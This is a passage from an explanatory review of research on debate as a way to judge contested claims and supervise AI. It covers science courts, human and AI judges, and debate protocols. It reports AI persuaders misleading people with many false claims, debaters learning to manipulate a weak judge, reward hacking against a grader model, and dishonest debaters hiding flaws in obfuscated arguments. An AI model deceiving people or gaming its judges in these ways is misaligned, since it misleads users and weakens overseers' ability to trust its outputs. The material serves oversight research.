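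Most of AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

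These results are the best evidence that Gish gallops work and that limits on length and speed can weaken them. But they come from conversations with one persuader and no opponent to point out the false claims. AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

### Whether truth helps when skill is equal

Most of these experiments tested political opinions, which have no agreed correct answers, so they cannot show whether the truth is easier to argue for. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions with known answers, mostly about physics and probability. The same model, GPT-4.5, argued for the true answer with some people and the false answer with others, so the persuader's skill was the same for both.

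In the main test of the first experiment, which used questions people had been unsure about, the model persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be chance. Truth did help on the first question each person discussed, which they had answered confidently. On that question, over two experiments, the model changed the minds of 84% of people when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. People who know something about a subject are probably better at spotting a bad argument about it.

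The model often persuaded even confident people. In another experiment, it argued against correct answers that people had been 95% sure of on average, and it succeeded in 42% of conversations. A message that only named the wrong answer succeeded 17% of the time.

Being told the right answer after each conversation helped people learn which models to trust. With this feedback, 21% gave up their correct answer to a model that had been wrong four times in a row, compared with 67% for a model that had been right four times. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could have been chance. Judges of contested empirical questions get no such feedback on the main question, which makes it harder for them to learn which debaters to trust. They can still check smaller claims, and a debater whose checkable claims keep turning out false deserves less trust on the rest.

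Jones and colleagues had no opposing debater either, so their results do not rule out the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They do suggest that truth has little advantage by itself with a judge who knows nothing about the subject. Most of the advantage would have to come from an opponent who exposes errors. The experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which debate helped judges and consultancy did not, suggests that this advantage exists but is modest.

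### Whether equally capable AI debaters would close the gap

Using two copies of one AI model would remove several of the differences between Wilf and Miller. Both copies would have the same memory, speed and time to prepare, and neither would have savings at stake. Two different models of similar size would be less evenly matched. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by about three points in persuasiveness, and the more persuasive one also beat GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger.

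Even identical copies of a model may not argue both sides equally well. The model's training data may contain far more text supporting one answer than the other. Its developer may also have trained it not to argue for some positions, a kind of influence that Hackenburg and colleagues warn about. Organisers can test for differences between debaters by repeating the debate with the sides swapped, before new judges. If the same debater wins both times, skill probably decided the result. If the debaters are identical copies and the same answer keeps winning, that answer may be true or the model may be better at arguing for it, and swapping sides cannot distinguish between these explanations.

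Equal skill also doesn't make a debate easier to follow. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so two such debaters could give a judge more than 70 to assess. Some of those claims might be part of an argument whose flaw neither debater can find. Even equally capable AI debaters would therefore need limits on length, and judges would need a way to check their claims.

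### Whether experts should debate fringe claims

Some experts think that debating is a mistake even for a skilled debater with the truth on their side. Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist, turned down $1 million from Steve Kirsch to debate vaccine safety, saying that only the strength and reproducibility of the evidence matter. David Gorski, a surgical oncologist, defends this decision in an essay for Science-Based Medicine (2026). He argues that live public debates with people who deny established science are spectacles that reward rhetoric, and that an unprepared scientist can do badly in them. He also argues that sharing a stage with such people suggests that there is a real scientific dispute. Better rules could help with the first problem but not the second, because the scientist gives the other side credibility by taking part at all.

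Gorski has softened his view a little. He was impressed by Mikhail Varshavski, a doctor and YouTuber who debated a roomful of supporters of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. When one of them agreed that Kennedy was well researched, Varshavski replied that Kennedy had said one in three children has diabetes, when the true figure is about one in 300. She conceded that it was a good point, then changed the subject to COVID-19. Gorski doubts that Varshavski changed her mind but thinks he may have influenced viewers.

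The essay also discusses six online experiments that Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published in 2019, with nearly 1,800 participants. Participants were given an interview with a science denier, and some were then given a reply from an advocate for science. The denier influenced participants most when nobody replied. Correcting the facts and exposing the denier's rhetorical tricks both helped. But in five of the six experiments, participants still ended up less favourable to what the science recommended than they had been before the exchange. On this evidence, as Schmid and Betsch also conclude, an expert should take part if the event will happen anyway and refuse if refusing would cancel it.

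Scott Alexander's account of the COVID-19 debate in Astral Codex Ten came out two years before Gorski's essay, but it works as a partial reply. He urges readers to watch the whole debate. Miller was afraid of freezing, yet he beat an opponent whose company had spent years developing its method. Miller had also been annoyed that bloggers were making money by promoting the lab leak while nobody had much reason to defend natural origin. Refusing to debate would not have taken away the bloggers' audience. The format was also very different from the shows that worry Gorski, with trained judges in relevant fields and hours of questions.

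Much of the disagreement arises because the two men have different kinds of question in mind. Gorski is writing mainly about claims that scientists have tested and rejected, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. A debate is unlikely to add to the evidence against them, and it may mislead the audience about how strong that evidence is. The origin of COVID-19 was still an open question, so there was less risk of making a settled matter look unsettled. People who challenge experts will usually say that their question is open too, so it makes sense to check first whether informed people with no stake in the answer disagree.

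Alexander's example also depended on finding someone like Miller, who was willing to take the financial risk and spend far longer preparing than most experts could. Alexander and Wilf had once discussed a bet on whether vitamin D helps against COVID-19, but they never agreed on terms.

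## Who judges, and how prior beliefs affect the judgment

### Finding a judge whom both sides accept

Two sides that want to debate must first agree on a judge, and they may be unable to when nearly all informed people hold the same view. Suppose that 1,000 people know enough to judge a debate about whether vaccines cause autism. Of these, 980 think vaccines do not, 5 think they do and 15 are undecided. The challenger, who argues that vaccines cause autism, will object to the 980, and the defender will object to the 5. That leaves the 15, who are undecided despite having seen the evidence that convinced almost everyone else. Some may be unusually careful, but others may weigh evidence badly or distrust the scientists who produced it, so the defender has reason to object to this group too.

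The sides could instead choose someone who has never studied the question. This judge has no opinion to defend but depends almost entirely on what the debaters say, which gives the more skilful debater a large advantage. Richard Talbott, a critic quoted by Jurs (2010) in *Science Court*, described the dilemma in 1978, arguing that anyone competent to understand a technical dispute has probably already developed "clear and firmly held views" about it.

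Debate is therefore easiest to arrange on questions that still divide informed people, or that are specialised enough for capable people in neighbouring fields to have no firm opinion. The COVID-19 debaters found two judges like this by advertising. Debates on nearly settled questions are harder to arrange, though these questions usually need debate least. The exception is when the consensus is wrong, as it occasionally is, because a debate would then be especially valuable.

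Organisers could also accept judges who have opinions and measure how far the debate moves them. A judge who starts 95% sure and ends 80% sure still favours the same side, but her odds have fallen from 19:1 to 4:1. She has treated the debate as evidence for the other side, with a Bayes factor of almost 5. However, a partisan judge can lie about her starting view. Choosing one judge from each camp avoids that problem but makes a split verdict likely.

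### The science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz faced the same difficulty when he tried to make debate part of government. He presented his idea to a congressional subcommittee in March 1967, according to Field's *Science Courts*, and published it in *Science* that year. Governments usually took scientific advice from committees. Kantrowitz objected that committee members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public. According to Jurs, Kantrowitz wanted to separate scientific questions from moral and political ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of distinguished scientific judges. Journalists named the proposal the "science court".

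The sociologist Allan Mazur had independently reached a similar idea. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, uses nuclear power to illustrate the separation of fact from value. Scientific judges could decide whether a given amount of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but they would have no special authority to decide how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity.

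President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member. Its 1976 plan worked roughly as follows:

1. The court would invite interested groups to apply and choose an advocate for each side.
2. Each side would list its factual claims. Any claim that the other side did not challenge would count as agreed.
3. The advocates would argue about the remaining claims in public and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, which Kantrowitz hoped would make them competent without being committed.
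4. The court would publish the agreed claims, its findings on the disputed ones, and a list of points on which the evidence did not allow a finding.

*Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 1977) described a court that would determine the state of scientific fact when an important and controversial public decision depended on it, but would not make policy.

Critics of the proposed science court doubted that anyone could separate facts from values cleanly. Barry Casper pointed out that choosing which factual questions matter is partly a political decision. A court that considered only deaths from reactor accidents could answer correctly but still mislead people about nuclear power by ignoring radioactive waste. Dorothy Nelkin argued that no judge would be free of predispositions. Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial procedures were better at being fair than at finding the truth. Others feared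 that the court's findings would acquire too much authority and that scientists with minority views would lose funding, and some compared the plan to the trial of Galileo.

Even so, the plan came close to being tested. About 250 people discussed it at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its most famous critic and ended up endorsing an experiment. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president, and the new White House had other priorities. The governor of Minnesota proposed a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but by the spring of 1978 a mediator had failed to get the utilities and their opponents to agree to it. Kantrowitz later blamed politicians and scientists in Washington, who he thought did not want an institution they could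 not easily control.

Mazur and Kantrowitz ran small versions at universities. In Mazur's, two scientists who thought the fields around power lines were dangerous listed their claims, and scientists who disagreed replied that the claims were vague and untestable. The first pair rewrote the list, and their opponents thought it was much improved. The two sides had testified at the same hearings for years without ever discussing their disagreements directly.

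Mazur concluded from these trials that separating fact from policy was easy in practice. He also found that the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than they had thought, and that nobody could settle the remaining disputes without more data. He therefore decided that a science court did not need judges, because they would usually have to call the question unanswerable. A referee could help the sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about. This would avoid the problem of choosing judges, but there would be no verdict. Judges can also give a probability when the data are incomplete, instead of calling the question unanswerable. Mazur's evidence is also weak, since he supported the idea and ended his own trial before any judges were involved.

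He also observed that in every trial, the side losing the political fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be persuaded. This may explain more about why the science court failed, since the winning side had little to gain from an impartial hearing, however good the judges were.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has since revived the proposal with different judges. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she describes Kantrowitz's division between facts and values as strict. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science*, her version would have juries of ordinary citizens deliberate about controversial policies. Citizens are easier to find than undecided experts, but her plan depends on whether debate helps people who lack expertise and may already have opinions.

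### Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. These people judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones.

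In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. The AI could cite web pages, including misinformation when it was defending a falsehood, but the judges had to rely on what it told them about those pages.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5. Accuracy was therefore 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher for sceptics, though the second difference could be due to chance. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, not because they gained more from debate than sceptics did.

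The harm came mainly from consultants who argued against a correct answer. Mainstream judges gave up the correct answer in about 60% of these sessions, and sceptics did so in 39%. Sceptics were also more likely to give up a wrong answer that a consultant was defending (28% versus 9%). They may have trusted the AI less, which helps when half of the consultants are wrong. In debates, an opponent could object, so mainstream judges needed that distrust less.

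Debate was less likely to correct a judge's wrong answer the more confident the judge had been at the start. It corrected 61.5% of wrong answers held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence, and a third of those held with high confidence.

Debate also improved judges' calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges who had listened to a consultant scored worse than if they had always claimed 50% confidence.

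The way judges were selected and the order in which they worked may exaggerate debate's lead. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful as a group and had more practice. Their accuracy before hearing any arguments was only about 2 points higher, so these advantages probably do not explain the whole difference.

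The researchers also used AI models as judges. Without special instructions, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was right 70.7% of the time, about the same as people (70.1%). When GPT-4o played a persona with the background and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona too. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges slightly less often with personas (66.1%) than without them (67.9%), so the extra accuracy must come from something other than judging more like people.

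The researchers added climate claims to check whether the results held on another subject, but showed them only to AI judges. Again, a consultant arguing for a falsehood sharply reduced accuracy, and debate was safer. However, nearly 80% of the 184 climate claims were true, so a judge could have scored that high by always answering "true".

### Judges who start with the wrong idea

Carro and colleagues published experiments in October 2026 that were a harder test of how prior beliefs affect judgment. They first asked people a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The debate was then about two narrower statements. One said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other that it paid for exploratory research and decided such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never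 existed will naturally prefer the second statement, which is false.

The five experiments had 507 participants in total. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so practice could not affect the results. The table shows how often human judges in the two studies were right before and after hearing the arguments.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
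| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues: correct general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Carro and colleagues: mistaken general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

People with a mistaken general belief gained most from debate, but they were still wrong more often than right afterwards. Across both groups, 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it, and only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer gave it up. Debate clearly did more good than harm, though almost two-thirds of the judges who began with the wrong answer kept it.

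The researchers also tested whether what judges learned from a debate helped them answer a different question on the same topic. Afterwards, 58.4% of judges answered the new question correctly, which is not clearly better than guessing.

Juries did only slightly better than individual judges from an overlapping pool. The researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes and counted their votes. After the debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% if more confident judges had more weight. When most of a group shared the mistaken belief, its majority was right only 41.7% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer made almost no difference.

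The AI judges were models from 2024 and 2025, generally weaker than the debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Most could already answer many of the questions correctly. Only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate after debate, rising from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop very unlikely to be chance. The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. This fairly summarizes the changes, but the larger models were still far more accurate than the human judges after debate.

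In other tests, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%). Before the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 3.5% of the time when assigned a false belief, compared with 91.8% without instructions, so it was evidently able to answer correctly but was following the instruction. The models were also told to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so these tests may partly measure how a model balances conflicting instructions.

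### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies found that debate helped people and that consultancy, on average, did not. This agreement is encouraging because the studies used different subjects, debaters and procedures. The average gain from debate was 7 points in the first study and 16 in the second, but the second study's judges started from a much lower level and had more errors to correct.

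The results for AI judges conflict. Rahman and colleagues found debate better than consultancy for every kind of AI judge they tried. Carro and colleagues found no significant difference with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. They suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge new information, and a model already trained on material about supersonic aircraft gets little new information from a debate about them. Another possible reason is that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater in ability to need its help. The researchers did not vary the gap in ability directly, so both explanations are tentative.

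Giving an AI judge beliefs also had opposite effects in the two studies. Personas made GPT-4o more accurate in the first, while planted beliefs made it much less accurate in the second. The most likely reason is that half of the planted beliefs directly supported the wrong answer, whereas each persona was a mix of demographic details and opinions, many of them irrelevant to the claim under debate. For now, asking an AI to play a sceptic is a poor substitute for finding a real one.

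### Biases of AI judges

An AI judge has no savings or reputation at stake, but it can be swayed by factors unrelated to the evidence, such as the order of speakers. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy depended on whether the debater with the true answer spoke first, while Qwen2.5-7B was less sensitive to order. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had led Carro and colleagues to expect a bias towards the second speaker when that debater can see what the first has said. They therefore had both debaters write at the same time and presented every debate in both orders.

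Swapping the order of the two sides cancels order bias in an average over 200 debates, but a single verdict can still be biased. Anyone using an AI to judge one important question should run the debate in both orders and distrust the verdict if it changes with the order.

The same arguments can also move AI judges with opposing beliefs further towards what they already believe. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, reading a debate raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with a planted true belief and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% among judges with a planted false belief.

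Discussion among the copies then moved them towards the majority. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from the mixture of models. Adding more copies of one model did not help, presumably because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

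Debaters can learn to exploit such weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to manipulate the judge. A bias that is small in an ordinary debate could therefore grow after debaters practise against the same judge thousands of times.

Length and a confident tone can also sway a judge. Both studies limited the length of arguments, to 100 words a turn in the later one, so they show little about whether AI judges prefer longer arguments. Neither separated tone from content. A simple test would be to rewrite an argument to be longer or sound more certain, without adding evidence, and see whether the verdict changes.

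### What claims with accepted answers leave out

Carro and colleagues note that people often have their strongest beliefs about subjects with no accepted answer. Experiments that score judges have to leave those subjects out. The researchers chose unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft, partly because people would have weaker opinions about them.

The COVID-19 study used a more heated subject, but its judges' beliefs hardly affected their answers to the specific claims. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%. Someone can distrust vaccines and still know that surgical masks filter better than homemade ones. In the other study, beliefs strongly affected people's answers, but people probably did not care much about those beliefs. In a dispute such as the origin of COVID-19, people may hold beliefs that they care about and that also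 strongly affect their answers. Rahman and colleagues used belief in a man-made virus only to classify people as sceptics, not as a claim to score.

Judges in both studies also had to choose between two answers. On an open question, the best answer may be that the evidence is too weak to decide, as Mazur found with power lines. A judge who is good at picking the true statement out of a pair may be bad at recognising when this is so.

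It is also hard to identify a biased judge when the answer is unknown. In these experiments, a judge who ignored a good argument for the truth was clearly mistaken. In an open dispute, a judge who is hard to persuade may be stubborn, or may have good reasons for her opinion that the debate did not address. Researchers could better approximate an open dispute by using old disputes that later evidence settled, and giving debaters only the evidence available at the time. The judges would have to be people who did not know how the dispute ended, or AI models trained before it was settled.

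## Narrowing a dispute to a point the judge can check

### Following one path through an argument

Even an open-minded judge may face far more evidence than she can check. Irving and colleagues designed debate so that she would not have to check it all. The debater who makes a claim breaks it into smaller claims that together imply it. The opponent picks the one he thinks is false. The first debater then breaks that one down, and they continue until they reach something the judge can check herself.

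Their example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob makes her split the total, and she says 95 are below 500 and 75 are above. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits it into 37 primes below 750 and 38 above, and Bob challenges the 38. Each split halves the range, so after about ten splits they reach a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Alice can't get rid of her error by moving it around, because a wrong total must have at least one wrong part.

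The time a debate saves the judge grows quickly with the size of the argument. Suppose an argument has four levels, and every claim rests on ten subclaims that must all be true. It then has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 end points. At five minutes each, a judge would need more than 800 hours to check them all. In a debate, the opponent picks one of the ten subclaims at each level, so the judge checks only one end point. An opponent who knew of a flaw would have led her to it, so if that end point holds up, she has some reason to trust the other 9,999.

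*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyzes mathematically how many bits of a debate's transcript the judge must inspect to reach the right answer. It concludes that even complex tasks need very few human judgments.

The rules are stricter than in an ordinary argument. A debater who switches to another line of argument loses, because the method assumes that both sides started with their best arguments. The evidence must also be genuine. In the original paper's only experiment, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels of the image, which they could not fake. The judge, a third program, saw only six pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

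Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about which problems debate can settle. It concerns judges who work efficiently, meaning that their work does not grow too fast as problems get bigger. On her own, such a judge can settle only the problems she can solve. With one adviser, she can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. (Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE.)

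The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and make no mistakes, that the judge applies a fixed procedure correctly, and that the question is precise enough for a computer. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy, not as a prediction about people. The assumption of unlimited computing power was the first to cause problems.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

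In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tried the method with people debating physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

Suppose a debater defends a false answer with a 100-step argument that depends on every step, and exactly one step is wrong. The honest opponent knows the answer is false, perhaps because he worked it out another way, but he doesn't know which step is wrong. If he picks a step at random for the judge to check, he has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, so she will almost certainly see a correct step and side with the dishonest debater. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, she would have to check 95 steps, which is the work that debate was supposed to save her.

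If the judge distrusted every long argument whose opponent insisted it contained a mistake somewhere, a dishonest opponent could discredit an honest argument by making the same claim. Whether the argument is flawed or honest, she sees one debater who calls it sound and another who says it contains an error he cannot find.

For example, a quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing its factors, and finding them may be practically impossible. A debater who falsely says the number is prime can claim that it has no factor below some value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. Barnes and Christiano doubt this trick would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain why the factors are so hard to find. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked just like honest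 ones.

In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if his answer were wrong. He argues for that claim in the same way, and repeats the process. Eventually he is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

Honest arguments caused difficulties too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote some of them out, about 30 claims covered less than half of an argument. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single end point, a level of certainty they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Even that would not be enough for a long argument, because if 100 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

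Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, but they did find remedies for some other tricks, such as exaggerating confidence. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and one debater honestly says so while the other says 99.99%. A judge who rewards whoever was closer to the result will favour the exaggerator 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was a scoring rule that heavily penalises debaters who are confident and wrong.

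### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way around the problem. In the original method, the opponent has to find the flaw. In theirs, he only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. It works roughly as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
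2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can link them, for example by saying that exactly one is false without saying which.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to examine and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim. In the last round, the judge checks what remains.

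The prover earns points if the estimator's probabilities turn out to be inconsistent from one round to the next, or wrong at the end, and she correctly said in which direction. She earns more for bigger errors, and later rounds count more.

In the 100-step example, the estimator says that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99% likely to be right. These estimates are consistent if exactly one step is wrong. To score well, the prover has to find the flawed step, the only one where 99% is badly off, but she doesn't know which it is either. If she picks any other step, the estimator was off by just one percentage point and she scores almost nothing, so making an argument too obscure for even her to check no longer helps her.

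Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, if she can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power wins on average. Both guarantees concern average scores, so a single debate can still go wrong.

The proof of the second guarantee shows that a good estimator exists but does not give a workable way to build one, so developers would have to hope that training finds it. The bound on the estimator's work also rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each step. By the paper's formula, going from two subclaims to ten multiplies the bound by about 84 million, so a long argument would have to be split a few pieces at a time.

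An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

where ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong. The lower ρ is, the more stable the argument.

They give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. The majority disappears only if a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, have critical flaws. In the worst case, a 25% chance of error in each favourable study therefore guarantees that the conclusion fails, so ρ is 1/0.25 = 4. In the 100-step argument, a 1% chance of error in each step is enough if the errors never coincide, so ρ is 100.

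Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could settle precise mathematical claims with computer-checked proofs and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They expect arguments in empirical science and law, which combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, to be fairly stable.

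An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that introduced an error into the main theorem. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

### Experiments with hidden texts

Early experiments mostly tested a simpler kind of debate, in which two sides argue freely for a few rounds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge short passages that the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people took part, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

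Many of the remaining mistakes looked fixable. In 46% of them, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third, the judge had ended the debate too early. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on the same collection of stories. A newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one.

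| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training a model to win debates of this kind also made judges more accurate.

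These gains may have come mostly from the quotations, since a judge who has not read a story will do better after seeing the relevant parts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. It covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges.

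Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the text worked better than debate. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone, and a judge as capable as the debaters did worse after a debate than alone. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

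### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require working out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic.

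Unlike the consultants in most earlier experiments, these consultants never had to defend an assigned answer, which makes the comparison fairer. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone and how much debate improved the judge's score.

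| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |

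The last two differences could easily be chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell from 14 points to 7.3 when the judge got simpler instructions, so some of the original gain came from instructions that had made consultancy look worse.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge had done its own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts it gave after a full debate. For gpt-oss-20B the figure was 31%, down from 82% with consultancy. Adding a critic seems to have led this judge to summarise the disagreement instead of testing the code. With only five pairs, and both conditions failing in the same two, the results don't show which condition matters more.

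*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes two cases that show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree of n points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The proposed program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic explained the correct minimum and gave an example where the program failed. With three points, the minimum is five, so a total of three is impossible. The judge worked this out for itself and changed its verdict.

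In the other case, a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The debate had narrowed the question to a single line that anyone could check, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, rejected the objection with high confidence. Its written table of checks included a special rule for zero that the program did not contain.

When debate helped, it was mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, so one good objection may be all a judge needs for a checkable problem. Judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

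### Training debaters against a judge

Most of these experiments used models without further training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied the effect of training a model through debate. Developers often train a model by having another model grade its answers, and the first model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge.

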